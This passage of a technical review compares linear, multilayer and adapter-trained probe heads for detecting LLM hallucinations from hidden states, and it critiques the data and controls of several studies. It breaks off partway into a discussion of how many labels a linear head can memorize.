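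The language model may also have already computed the nonlinear combinations that a linear head can't compute itself. The feed-forward network in each layer can combine features nonlinearly and add the result to the hidden state, and a head at layer 15 takes as input the hidden state after fifteen rounds of this processing. If "exactly one of f and c" helps to predict the next word, some earlier layer may well have computed it, and a linear head can then read it directly.

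If only a multilayer head succeeds, the head itself may have combined features from the model's activations to detect the hallucination. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which uses a linear head to detect answers that a source text doesn't support, warns that a multilayer probe "can compute the target itself".

### Matched comparisons on frozen hidden states

Multilayer heads go back at least to SAPLMA, which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced in 2023 in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. SAPLMA is a small network that takes a hidden state from one layer of the language model as input and predicts whether a statement is true. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, credits Azaria and Mitchell with showing early on that such a classifier can be more reliable than the model's own stated confidence. Later researchers kept the procedure and began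 to ask whether it needed the network.

#### Quantized models

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, compared the two heads on three models of seven to eight billion parameters, with their weights rounded to four bits to save memory. The multilayer head had two hidden layers, of 256 and 64 units. Both heads read the last token of a ready-made answer. Each of the four datasets had 400 items, about half of them true: TruthfulQA, the question-answering part of HaluEval, the Wikipedia claims of FEVER, and a synthetic set of simple facts such as capitals and chemical symbols. The AUROCs for Llama, Mistral and Qwen, in that order, were:

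| Dataset | Linear head | Multilayer head |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.914, 0.904, 0.915 | 0.914, 0.908, 0.925 |
| FEVER | 0.955, 0.960, 0.921 | 0.953, 0.959, 0.927 |
| HaluEval | 0.998, 0.998, 0.997 | 0.998, 0.998, 0.998 |
| Synthetic | 1.00, 0.998, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.999, 1.00 |

The heads scored within 0.01 of each other in all twelve cells, and the multilayer head led by about 0.002 on average. Only half of the cells are informative, because the linear head left almost no room for improvement on HaluEval and the synthetic set. The synthetic scores may also be inflated. Aiersilan built that set from 78 facts, with one true and one false item for each. Reaching 400 items from those 156 presumably required repeats, so copies of a test item could appear in the training data.

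The small sample limits what can be concluded from the other six cells. Each head was trained on 70% of the items, or 280 examples, and even a linear head can usually fit that many whatever their labels. A multilayer head has little chance of learning a subtle interaction from so few. The test sets had 80 items, so the standard error of an AUROC near 0.91 is about 0.03. The study is good evidence that a hidden layer doesn't help with a few hundred paired answers, but it can't rule out a pattern that would take thousands of examples to learn.

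On the synthetic set, both heads ranked the items almost perfectly, but the multilayer head classified 97.5% to 99.2% of them correctly and the linear head only 91.3% to 96.3%. The fixed cut-off of 0.5 was in the wrong place for the linear head's scores. Moving it would have removed most of the difference, so a gain in accuracy alone is not evidence of nonlinear structure.

#### English, Hindi and Hinglish

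Singh used answers that the models generated themselves. Three models of similar size answered 5,674 questions about supplied passages in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two languages. A program created the Hinglish by replacing some of the nouns, verbs and other content words in Hindi text with English ones. Singh labelled an answer faithful if it shared enough words with the reference answer. Singh read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and at the last token of the answer. The multilayer head had one hidden layer of 64 units.

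The table gives the multilayer head's AUROC minus the linear head's. These differences show a pattern only when sorted by how common the rarer label was.

| Model and language | Share of the rarer label | End of prompt | End of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, English | 39% | +0.030 | +0.009 |
| Llama, Hinglish | 24% | +0.002 | +0.006 |
| Llama, Hindi | 24% | +0.005 | +0.003 |
| Qwen, English | 19% | +0.008 | +0.013 |
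| Llama, English | 14% | +0.001 | +0.007 |
| Qwen, Hinglish | 6% | −0.006 | −0.004 |
| Qwen, Hindi | 3% | −0.003 | −0.029 |
| Mistral, Hinglish | under 1% | −0.194 | −0.011 |
| Mistral, Hindi | under 1% | −0.057 | −0.008 |

The multilayer head was ahead in all ten comparisons where the rarer label made up at least 14% of the answers, by 0.008 on average, and behind in the other eight. The worst case is Mistral on Hinglish prompts, where AUROC fell from 0.893 to 0.699. At most 22 of those 2,242 answers (under 1%) were faithful, and each of the three test folds contained about seven. Moving one faithful answer from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes that fold's AUROC by about 0.14. Singh attributes the drop to overfitting, which seems right, although some of it could be chance.

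The ten small gains are harder to dismiss, since they are all in the same direction. The design also favoured the linear head, because Singh tested both heads at the layer where the linear one did best. But Singh does not report tuning the L2 penalty, and a better-tuned linear head might do as well as the multilayer one. In the study by Lee, Seo and Lim, a heavier penalty raised the linear head's AUROC by 0.022 on instruction-tuned models, more than twice the average gain in Singh's comparison.

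### Large gains at the level of tokens

Liang and Wang argue the opposite, that linear heads capture only shallow relationships and miss nonlinear ones in the deeper layers. They trained a linear and a multilayer head on Qwen2.5 7B, using entity annotations from Obeso and colleagues, and tested both on single tokens in four datasets. Qwen generated the texts in LongFact and its augmented version. Llama 3.1 8B generated the medical answers in HealthBench and the trivia answers, so on these two datasets the heads were tested on another model's text.

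| Dataset | Head | AUC | R@0.1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Linear | 0.902 | 0.689 | 0.883 | 0.528 |
| LongFact | Multilayer | 0.953 | 0.702 | 0.890 | 0.572 |
| LongFact, augmented | Linear | 0.889 | 0.610 | 0.304 | 0.580 |
| LongFact, augmented | Multilayer | 0.940 | 0.640 | 0.483 | 0.078 |
| HealthBench | Linear | 0.965 | 0.735 | 0.396 | 0.380 |
| HealthBench | Multilayer | 0.955 | 0.770 | 0.323 | 0.490 |
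| TriviaQA | Linear | 0.834 | 0.173 | 0.118 | 0.326 |
| TriviaQA | Multilayer | 0.922 | 0.689 | 0.389 | 0.448 |

Gains of 0.05 on LongFact and 0.09 on TriviaQA would be far larger than any in the matched comparisons. But the accuracy and AUC columns in the published table are identical to four decimal places in all eight rows. The two measures would not normally be equal even in one row, so one column is almost certainly a copy of the other.

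#### Is it AUC or accuracy?

Precision and recall help to decide which measure the numbers are. Let π be the share of tokens that are hallucinated, R the recall and P the precision. The detector misses a fraction π(1 − R) of all tokens and wrongly flags a fraction πR(1 − P)/P. Accuracy is one minus the sum of these, so:

π = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

Both heads were given the same tokens, so they should imply the same share π. On HealthBench, treating the duplicated number as accuracy gives a π of 2.94% for the linear head and 2.93% for the multilayer head. Such close agreement would be unlikely if the number were an AUC. The implied shares are also similar on the augmented LongFact data (6.3% and 5.9%) and on TriviaQA (5.3% and 6.2%). On the original LongFact data they are 18% and 9.5%, so at least one figure must be wrong or come from a different set of tokens.

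The TriviaQA row supports the same reading. The linear head caught 17.3% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 10%. As a detector raises more false alarms, each additional one normally brings fewer additional catches. If that holds here, the head could not catch all the errors before the false-alarm rate reached 58%, and its AUROC could be at most 0.71, which is below the published value of 0.834.

If the numbers are accuracies, we can learn little about the heads from them. Only about 3% of the HealthBench tokens are hallucinated, so a detector that flags no tokens would have an accuracy of 0.971, better than either head. In that case, the apparent reversal on HealthBench, where the linear head leads by 0.01, means only that the multilayer head flagged more tokens. On the augmented LongFact data, the multilayer head's recall fell from 0.580 to 0.078. It flagged almost nothing, and its accuracy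 of 0.940 is about what a detector that flags nothing would get.

#### The frozen model and the training loss

Liang and Wang also report that the language-modelling loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, falls faster with the multilayer head. They describe the language model as frozen, but a frozen model's loss can't fall. The KL penalty in their training objective also raises doubt about whether the model was frozen. This term keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to the original ones, and they explain it as a constraint on a model with LoRA adapters. Without adapters the term is always zero, so removing it should have no effect, but in their ablation it lowered R@0.1 by 0.055.

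One explanation is that adapters were active in some of the runs, in which case the heads were not all compared on frozen states. Another is random variation between runs, which was 0.055, more than the multilayer head gained in R@0.1 on three of the four datasets.

The objective has three other parts: a focal loss that concentrates on hard tokens, a term for whole entities and a term that discourages too many high scores. Removing any one of them lowered R@0.1 by 0.139 to 0.441. Liang and Wang present this objective as part of their method for the multilayer head and don't state whether the linear head was also trained with it. If it wasn't, the loss function could account for the entire difference between the two heads.

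R@0.1 is the most reliable measure here, since it isn't duplicated and doesn't depend on where the cut-off lies. The multilayer head scores higher on all four datasets. The gains are 0.013 on LongFact, 0.029 on its augmented version and 0.035 on HealthBench. On TriviaQA the score rises from 0.173 to 0.689, but the multilayer head's value of 0.6891 is identical to the linear head's value on LongFact and may be a copying error. Leaving TriviaQA aside, the multilayer head seems to catch 1 to 3.5 percentage points more of the errors, provided that both heads had the same loss and the language model really was frozen.

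#### Why long generated text might be different

Even if these results are unreliable, a hidden layer could help more with long texts than with paired answers. A head that reads the last token of a short answer performs the same task each time, but a token-level head has to score names, dates, quantities, citations and the ordinary words between them, and error may lie along a different direction for each. The mean differences of separate datasets are nearly perpendicular (see the previous section), and the same could be true of entity types within one text.

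A linear head can only add such directions together, so the direction that works for citations adds noise to the scores of dates. A multilayer head can switch a direction on and off. Let t be 1 for tokens in a date and 0 elsewhere, and let k be a large number. The unit

ReLU(u·h − k(1 − t))

outputs ReLU(u·h) inside dates and zero everywhere else, so u can specialize in wrong dates. One long answer also supplies hundreds of labelled tokens, although tokens from the same answer are far from independent examples.

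Singh's English results are compatible with such an effect. The multilayer head gained 0.011 on average there, compared with 0.002 on Aiersilan's ready-made answers, but those were short answers with one label each, and both gains are small. A proper test would train both heads on the same tokens and layer with the same loss, tune each head's regularization and repeat the runs. Liang and Wang chose the right setting for this test but did not control it tightly enough.

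### A more flexible head or a wider input

Other large heads compute a nonlinear function and also take many layers and tokens as input, whereas the linear head takes a single hidden state. A detector such as the one in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025), which uses all layers to detect a signature of hallucination, can therefore improve on a linear head simply because it has more input. Separating the effect of nonlinearity from that of the larger input requires testing a linear head on the larger input or a nonlinear head on a single hidden state.

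#### Five nonlinear heads

In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained five heads on answers that Llama 2 7B gave to questions about Wikipedia passages. A second language model judged whether the passage supported each answer. Llama's hidden states covered 32 layers and up to 96 tokens, or at most 3,072 positions. None of the heads is linear, and three are small transformers, which use attention to weigh the positions against one another.

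| How the head reads the hidden states | AUROC on the training pool | AUROC on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| One average over all layers and tokens | 0.953 | 0.744 |
| One average per layer | 0.866 | 0.807 |
| Attention over all positions at once | 0.926 | 0.849 |
| Attention over tokens in each layer, then over layers | 0.895 | 0.858 |
| Attention over layers at each token, then over tokens | 0.919 | 0.829 |

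Salehmohamed and colleagues describe the five heads as increasing in capacity and infer that the signal is spread across layers and tokens. The training scores complicate the claim about capacity, because the simplest head had the highest training score and the lowest test score. It was flexible enough to fit its averaged input very closely, but what it learned did not carry over to new answers. Averaging 3,072 positions into one vector probably obscures a signal that is strong in only a few of them, and the better heads kept those positions separate. The improvement from 0.744 to 0.858 came from a richer input and a suitable way of reading it. Because the comparison included no linear head, it is not evidence for or against error being linearly readable.

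#### ACT-ViT

*Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) treats the hidden states of an answer as an image, with layers and tokens as its two dimensions. Its detector, ACT-ViT, reduces this image to 8 layers by 100 tokens, applies the same linear projection at every position and passes the result to a vision transformer. The paper tests ACT-ViT on 15 combinations of three language models and five datasets. The main baseline is a linear head at the single layer and token that performed best on validation data.

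ACT-ViT, trained separately for each combination, scored higher than that linear head in 11 of the 15, by 0.019 on average over all 15. A plain multilayer head trained on the same reduced grid scored lower than the linear head in 14 of 15, by 0.033 on average. Both large heads are nonlinear and read the same wide input, so neither property can explain the difference between their scores.

The difference lies in how they are built. For a model with 4,096-entry hidden states, the flattened grid contains about 3.3 million numbers. Each hidden unit in a plain multilayer head needs a separate weight for every one of these numbers, and the head would have to learn that a pattern at the fifth token means the same as one at the sixth. ACT-ViT shares its projection across positions and can attend to whichever position is informative. That position varies a good deal. On a dataset of questions about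 film roles, the best position for Mistral was the first token at layer 14, and using it for Llama or Qwen lowered AUROC by about 0.07. Applying a linear head at every position and taking the highest score might capture part of the same benefit, but Bar-Shalom and colleagues don't include this method in their main comparison.

#### Two classifiers on the same features

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) most clearly separate the effect of the type of classifier from the effect of its input, in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*. They summarized the hidden states of nine layers by taking the maximum and the extreme quantiles of each entry over an answer's tokens, and compressed the result to 896 features without using labels. They then gave the same features to a logistic regression and a random forest, a nonlinear classifier that averages the votes of many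 decision trees. No question appeared in both the training and test data.

The forest had the higher AUROC in six of eight combinations of model and dataset, by 0.038 to 0.101. The logistic regression was ahead in the other two, by 0.008 and 0.005, both on TriviaQA, which is by far the largest dataset with 99,600 answers per model. Since both classifiers had the same input, the forest's lead on the smaller datasets could come from nonlinear structure that the other studies failed to find, or from the logistic regression overfitting. The results fit overfitting better, because more data should reduce it but should make a real nonlinear pattern easier to learn.

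The logistic regression also improved with fewer features. On TruthfulQA with Llama, its AUROC rose from 0.794 with all 896 features to 0.831 with 256. In a separate analysis of Qwen, with a slightly different cross-validation scheme, Sharma and colleagues fitted it to 64 features from a single layer. At the best layers it reached 0.879 on TruthfulQA and 0.890 on TyDiQA, a set of questions with supporting passages. The forest, with 896 features from nine layers, scored 0.878 and 0.879. Much of the forest's lead in the main comparison therefore probably came from overfitting less than a logistic regression with too many features.

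## Heads trained together with low-rank adapters

In the better-controlled comparisons, adding a hidden layer to a probe on frozen states raised AUROC by about 0.01 or less on average. Low-rank adapters have a larger effect. On long answers by Llama 3.1 8B, Obeso and colleagues raised AUROC from 0.854 to 0.894 by training adapters together with a linear head. At the settings that produced this score, the adapters also lowered the quality of the language model's writing, so the gain is less useful when the adapted model also has to generate the text.

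### How the head and the adapters train together

The layers above the head, two in the 8B model and four in the 70B model, have no adapters. They still receive altered hidden states, so the model's next-token probabilities change along with the detector's scores.

For a single token with label y and predicted probability p, the loss changes with the score at a rate of p − y. With frozen states, training can change only the head's weights w and its offset. With adapters, training also passes the error back to the hidden state h′, where it equals (p − y)w. If a false token (y = 1) gets a probability of 0.3, training pushes the adapters to move its hidden state by a positive multiple of 0.7w, which raises its score. Correct tokens produce a push in the opposite direction. Because all tokens share the same adapters, training can separate false tokens from correct ones only where something in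 the text or in the model's processing distinguishes them.

#### A loss for "born in 2002"

Because often only one token in a labelled entity is wrong, the training loss has two parts:

probe loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × entity loss

The token loss adds up the logistic penalty over all tokens, with the tenfold weight inside entities, and the entity loss applies it only to each entity's highest-scoring token. Suppose that "born in 2002" is labelled false because the year is wrong, and that the tokenizer splits it into four tokens. One head gives a high score only to the last token, while another gives every token a moderate score:

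| Token | Precise head | Broad head |
|---|---|---|
| born | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| in | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 02 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Token loss, before weighting | 6.32 | 2.04 |
| Entity loss | 0.11 | 0.51 |

The token loss favours the broad head because it penalizes the precise head for low scores on "born", "in" and "20", which contain no error. The entity loss favours the precise head. For a correct entity, the entity loss is small only if every token has a low score.

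The entity loss would work poorly at the start of training because it adjusts only the highest-scoring token, which at first may well be "in". Obeso and colleagues therefore start with ω at 0, so that every token contributes, and raise it to 1 during training. In the example, the combined loss begins to favour the precise head only when ω passes 0.99, because the token loss covers four tokens at ten times the weight. If the software sums the terms as the formula does, most of the sharpening happens at the very end of training.

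When ω reaches 1, the words between entities drop out of the loss altogether, and nothing in it then discourages false alarms on them.

#### Two ways to limit drift

A second term limits how far the language model moves:

total loss = (1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × penalty

Obeso and colleagues tried two penalties. The first is the language-modelling loss, which measures how badly the adapted model predicts the next token of the training answers. The second is the KL divergence between the adapted model's next-token probabilities q and the original model's probabilities r, which is the sum of q × ln(q/r) over the vocabulary.

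Suppose the original model assigns probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 to two possible next tokens. If the adapted model assigns them 0.87 and 0.13, the divergence is 0.87 × ln(0.87/0.90) + 0.13 × ln(0.13/0.10), or about 0.005. If it assigns them 0.74 and 0.26, the divergence is about 0.10.

The KL divergence is zero when the adapters do nothing, so this penalty can only keep the model close to its original behaviour. The language-modelling loss can itself cause drift, because the model can lower it by fitting the training answers more closely. Most of the published detection scores, including the main results, come from the language-modelling penalty with λ = 0.01, which gives the probe loss 99 times the weight of the penalty.

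### Scores on long answers, trivia and mathematics

The two Llama detectors trained on about 25,000 answers written by five language models, most of them long. The tests covered long factual answers (LongFact), medical answers (HealthBench), short trivia answers (TriviaQA) and 500 mathematics problems (MATH). Obeso and colleagues report these scores for the linear head on frozen states and the adapter-trained head:

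| Model and test | AUROC, linear | AUROC, adapters | R@0.1, linear | R@0.1, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, LongFact | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.588 | 0.680 |
| 8B, HealthBench | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.584 | 0.680 |
| 8B, TriviaQA | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.765 | 0.906 |
| 8B, MATH | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.574 | 0.691 |
| 70B, LongFact | 0.867 | 0.905 | 0.645 | 0.723 |
| 70B, HealthBench | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.648 | 0.712 |
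| 70B, TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.983 | 0.859 | 0.949 |
| 70B, MATH | 0.864 | 0.875 | 0.688 | 0.648 |

The adapters reduced the share of missed errors at a 10% false-alarm rate by about 22% in both models on LongFact, and by 60% or more on TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the 8B model's linear head did worse than the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which requires no training and scored 0.938. The probe beat entropy only when it was trained with adapters.

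Some LongFact test questions probably share a topic with training questions, because the researchers expanded the dataset with 20 questions on each of 1,000 topics and split training from test data by question, not by topic. This overlap could favor adapters, which have more capacity than a linear head to memorize facts about a topic. But it explains little of the difference between the heads, because the training data contained no HealthBench answers and the gains there are 0.040 and 0.033, close to the 0.040 and 0.038 on LongFact.

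The exception is the 70B model on MATH, where AUROC rises by 0.011 but R@0.1 falls from 0.688 to 0.648. A few correct solutions at the top of the ranking could cause this. A solution's score on MATH is the highest score of any token in it, so one token with a spuriously high score is enough to rank a correct solution near the top. The drop may also be chance. If about a quarter of the 500 solutions were wrong, the drop amounts to five fewer detected errors, and each R@0.1 would have a standard error of about 0.04. The safer conclusion is that the adapters brought no clear benefit here, rather than that they did harm.

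#### Three more models

Obeso and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other models, with only 2,000 training answers each, all written by the model itself. The LongFact results were:

| Model | AUROC, linear | AUROC, adapters | R@0.1, linear | R@0.1, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.820 | 0.873 | 0.536 | 0.621 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.838 | 0.895 | 0.543 | 0.665 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.848 | 0.889 | 0.575 | 0.676 |

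The gains are slightly larger than for the Llama models, despite less than a tenth of the training data. Each of the 2,000 answers contains dozens of labelled entities, which may explain why tens of millions of adapter parameters did not overfit. The gain is less stable for Mistral than for the other two models. On the expanded question set, it was only 0.017 for Mistral, compared with 0.047 for Gemma and 0.049 for Qwen.

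On the 8B model's answers, the linear head and the adapter-trained head each performed about equally well across dates, people, organizations and the other common entity types. This gives little support to the idea that a linear head fails on long texts because each type needs its own direction.

### Label noise and the limits of the score

In the audit with planted errors, Claude found 729 of 904. It correctly labelled every extracted entity that contained a planted error. The other 175 errors were in passages it never extracted, which the evaluation ignores. The errors in the scored labels are therefore mostly false positives, from the 15.8% of correct entities that Claude wrongly flagged.

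Let a be the share of "false" labels that belong to correct entities. If the detector's scores are unrelated to these labelling mistakes, a perfect detector would get an AUROC of 1 − a/2, because it would rank the mislabelled entities no higher than other correct ones. Suppose a third of all entities are labelled "false", which is about the share that *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) found to be unsupported or unverifiable in answers by Gemma 3 12B to similar questions. With 15.8% of correct entities mislabelled, a is 0.375 and the AUROC ceiling is 0.81.

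The linear heads score above this ceiling, and the adapter-trained heads score higher still. One possible explanation is that Claude makes fewer mistakes on real answers than in the audit. Obeso and colleagues suspect the opposite, because the audit used facts from Wikipedia, which are easy to look up. The other explanation is that the detectors wrongly flag many of the same correct entities that Claude does, presumably obscure ones that are hard to confirm. Part of a high score would then reflect agreement with Claude rather than detection of errors, and a head with more capacity could learn Claude's labeling habits more closely.

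This can't account for the whole gain from adapters, because they also helped in three of four cases on TriviaQA and MATH, where the labels come from known answers rather than a web search. Nor have the detectors merely learned one annotator's quirks. When the larger Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 answers, AUROC was about 0.01 higher than with the original labels. However, two models from the same company may both tend to label the same obscure facts as hallucinations.

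### What the adapters do to the generator

Obeso and colleagues measured the side effects on Llama 3.1 8B. The KL divergence in the table below is the per-token average over the original model's answers. For the win rate, GPT-4.1 compared the adapted model's answers with the original's, so 50% means equal quality. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and the AUROC is for LongFact.

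| Setting | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head, model unchanged | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.01 (default) | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
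| KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

At the default setting, the adapted model loses about two in three comparisons and scores 3.5 points lower on MMLU. A heavier language-modelling penalty restores much of the quality, but the model's divergence from the original rises from 0.050 to 0.061. This is consistent with the concern that the penalty rewards fitting the training answers.

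The KL penalty at λ = 0.5 works much better, reducing the divergence to about a twentieth of its unpenalized value while keeping 0.036 of the 0.040 gain in AUROC. This is possible because the penalty constrains the next-token probabilities and not the hidden state. A hidden state with 4,096 entries can shift in directions that barely affect the output of the last two layers, and the head can detect the shift.

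The win rate of 52.8% supports at most a claim of no measurable loss in writing quality, not an improvement. At λ = 0.9999, where the penalty leaves almost no room for change, the win rate was 46.3%, and its confidence interval excluded 50%. An almost unchanged model should not differ from the original by that much. The intervals come from resampling the judged comparisons, so they omit other sources of variation, such as differences between training runs. The evidence is also limited to one model, and among the settings with adapters, the researchers report R@0.1 only for the default, not for those with a KL penalty.

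### Whose text the detector was tested on

For all of the scores so far, the researchers generated the test answers with the original models, without adapters, and then passed them through the adapted ones. The AUROC values of 0.894 without the KL penalty and 0.890 with it therefore measure how well an adapted model scores text that it did not generate. In live use with a single model, the adapted model also generates the text that it scores.

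That text can differ noticeably. With the head at the last layer and only a light penalty, the adapted Llama 8B answered a question about collagen and arthritis by listing studies and then stating that it could not find them. The original model cited studies without this warning. Obeso and colleagues saw such warnings only anecdotally, and only with the head at the last layer. Even a small change per token can lead to a different answer over a thousand tokens, because each token affects the ones that follow.

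Cross-model transfer gives a rough idea of the risk. Detectors lost only about 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC on text from a different model, and an adapted Llama with a KL penalty is much closer to the original Llama than Gemma is. But transfer between models would not reveal whether the adapted model avoids the errors that show most clearly in its hidden states. If it does, the remaining errors would be the ones its detector is worst at finding, and the AUROC might fall even as the text improved.

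#### Stopping answers during generation

In one experiment, Obeso and colleagues ran the detector live while five models answered the short factual questions of SimpleQA. They used adapters trained with a KL penalty of 0.5 and stopped an answer as soon as any token scored above 0.5. Accuracy on the attempted questions rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5, but the models attempted only 14% to 26% as many questions as before.

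For every 1,000 questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 761 without monitoring and got 212 right. With monitoring it attempted 191 and got 96 right. If the two runs otherwise gave the same answers, the monitor stopped 454 of 549 wrong answers (83%) and 116 of 212 right ones (55%).

If each additional false alarm brings fewer additional catches than the last, the results at this single cut-off imply an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.81. On TriviaQA, the same model's detector had an AUROC of 0.983 with the default penalty. The live text may explain part of the gap, but the tasks also differ. The TriviaQA set contains only questions that the model gets consistently right or consistently wrong, and only the answer's tokens count. On SimpleQA, one false alarm on any word ends the answer, and the last stage of training does nothing to prevent alarms outside entities. Scoring the adapted and the original model's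 answers to the same questions would isolate the effect of the live text.

Heads trained on frozen states have a similar problem if the language model changes later. Prasad and colleagues trained detectors on the frozen Gemma 3 12B and then used reinforcement learning to make the model correct its own errors. The main detector had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. On the retrained model's own text and hidden states, it had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56. Those figures also include errors by a separate probe that first locates the entities, so they don't show how much the retraining alone worsened detection.

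### One model or two

A developer can avoid the trade-off by having the original model write the answer and the adapted model read it in a second pass. The detector then doesn't change the text, and the conditions match those of the benchmark. The developer doesn't need a KL penalty, so they can use the highest-scoring adapters.

The second pass nearly doubles the computation because it runs 30 of the 32 layers for every token. It needs little extra memory for weights, since both passes share the original model and the adapters add only about half a percent, but it needs its own cache of attention keys and values because the adapters change them. Once a paragraph is complete, the second pass can process all of its tokens in parallel, which takes much less time than generating them. Stopping an error mid-sentence requires running both passes at every token.

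For the 8B model, the second pass raises AUROC to 0.894, from 0.890 for a single adapted model with the stronger KL penalty. That gain would not justify doubling the computation. The better reason for a second pass is that the writing is guaranteed to stay the same and the test scores apply directly. A linear head on frozen states has both advantages and adds almost no computation, but its AUROC is 0.854.

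A detector that runs in a second pass over the text can use a different model from the one that generated it. In cross-model tests by Obeso and colleagues, detectors built on larger models scored higher on every model's text. They also had more adapter parameters, which may explain part of their advantage. All the detectors scored higher on text from smaller models, perhaps because larger models' text includes correct facts that the detector's underlying model hasn't learned.

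Training costs little compared with annotation in either arrangement. Training the 8B detector took less than two hours on a single H100 GPU, whereas annotating the 22,000 long training answers at $0.70 each would cost about $15,000.

### What more parameters alone achieve

Adapters add tens of millions of trainable parameters, which might improve detection however they are used. To help test this, Obeso and colleagues ran a baseline in which they showed a language model its own answer, quoted one sentence from it and asked whether the sentence contained a hallucination. They used only sentences whose marked entities were all supported or all hallucinated. Without training, the probability of "Yes" gave an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers.

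The researchers then trained low-rank adapters to make the model answer "Yes" or "No" correctly, using 10,000 examples for the long answers. This was only marginally better than simply asking the model, so adding parameters and labels is not enough by itself. This baseline also had an advantage over a token-level probe, because it could process the whole sentence before answering, while the probe has to score each token as it arrives.

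But the baseline differs from the adapter-trained head in more than one way. The probe has a label for every token, so it gets far more feedback from each answer than the baseline, which has one label per sentence. The baseline's verdict also has to pass through the final layers and come out as a word, rather than through a new output at layer 30 like the probe's. The researchers chose the wording of the question before training, and they acknowledge that tuning the wording and the model together might have worked better. The experiment shows that the number of parameters can't explain the result by itself, but it doesn't identify which of the other differences matters.

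Two papers from 2026 suggest that adapters need a detection loss to make errors easier to detect from hidden states. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) trained rank-32 adapters together with a three-layer neural network at the middle layer to detect statements that a supplied document does not support. For Llama 2 7B, the AUROC for separating hallucinated tokens from others by their middle-layer hidden states rose from 0.789 to 0.896. Adapters trained only to reproduce reference answers did not improve the AUROC, and for Llama 3.1 8B it fell to 0.737. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) also found that ordinary fine-tuning with small sets of added parameters had inconsistent effects on linear heads.

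Ridder and colleagues also found that preserving the model's ability to write only slightly reduces detection performance. With Qwen3 4B, AUROC was 0.927 when the adapters trained on both language modelling and detection, and 0.931 when they trained on detection alone. The KL penalty lowered AUROC by the same 0.004 in the Llama experiments. Joint training also reduced hallucinations in the generated text, but the detection scores again come from answers written by other models.

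Their study independently tests a Llama 3.1 8B detector released by Obeso and colleagues and trained with a KL penalty of 0.05. Its AUROC for whole answers averaged 0.83 over four question-answering datasets. This is respectable for a detector trained on a different kind of error, but the test did not include a linear probe for comparison, so it does not replicate the gain from adapters.

### The missing multilayer head

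Obeso and colleagues report only linear heads, with and without adapters. Adapters alter the features that the head reads, and they also make the score a more flexible function of the original hidden states, because the layers between the adapters and the head are nonlinear. A multilayer head on frozen states would add flexibility without altering the features. If it matched the 0.89 reached with adapters on the same LongFact answers, adapters would be unnecessary for detection. If it stayed near the 0.854 reached without them, the gain would have to come from the adapters' changes to the model.

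Liang and Wang used the same annotations and the same Qwen model, but they scored single tokens, whereas Obeso and colleagues scored whole entities, so a number from one study can't serve as a baseline for the other. Liang and Wang's hidden layer added only 0.013 to R@0.1 on LongFact, whereas adapters added 0.122 for Qwen. This suggests that adapters help more than a hidden layer can, but the evidence is weak because of the doubts about Liang and Wang's training.

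Even a well-tuned multilayer head would be an incomplete comparison, because it reads only one token's hidden state, while adapters can add information from earlier tokens that this state lacked. A fairer baseline would apply its own attention to the frozen states of the surrounding tokens.

Prasad and colleagues built such a head, which uses attention to weight all the tokens of an entity at layers 20 and 30 of the frozen Gemma 3 12B. It achieved the validation AUROC of 0.94 mentioned above. The head has about 16 million weights, roughly 4,000 times as many as a linear head on the same model, although they describe their probes as having extremely low expressivity.

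The 0.94 is higher than any adapter-trained score on LongFact, but the conditions were very different. Prasad and colleagues had about 77,000 annotated answers, a newer language model and a different annotator. Their head also reads an entity only after it is complete, so it can't flag one partway through. The result shows that a detector can score very well on long text without any change to the language model, given a large head and enough data. Whether adapters would still help at that scale is an open question.

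## Overfitting and performance on new data

Few hallucination studies have as much data as Prasad and colleagues, who trained their attention head on 77,000 annotated answers. Many use only a few hundred or a few thousand, which makes overfitting a concern for every kind of head. Even linear heads, often thought too simple to overfit, can memorize a great deal of their training data because they have a weight for each of the thousands of entries in a hidden state.

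### How many labels a linear head can memorize

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways in which a linear classifier can divide a set of points into two classes. Suppose that a head has N adjustable numbers (its weights and its offset) and that p points lie in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line. Of the 2^p possible labellings, the head can separate exactly:

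C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

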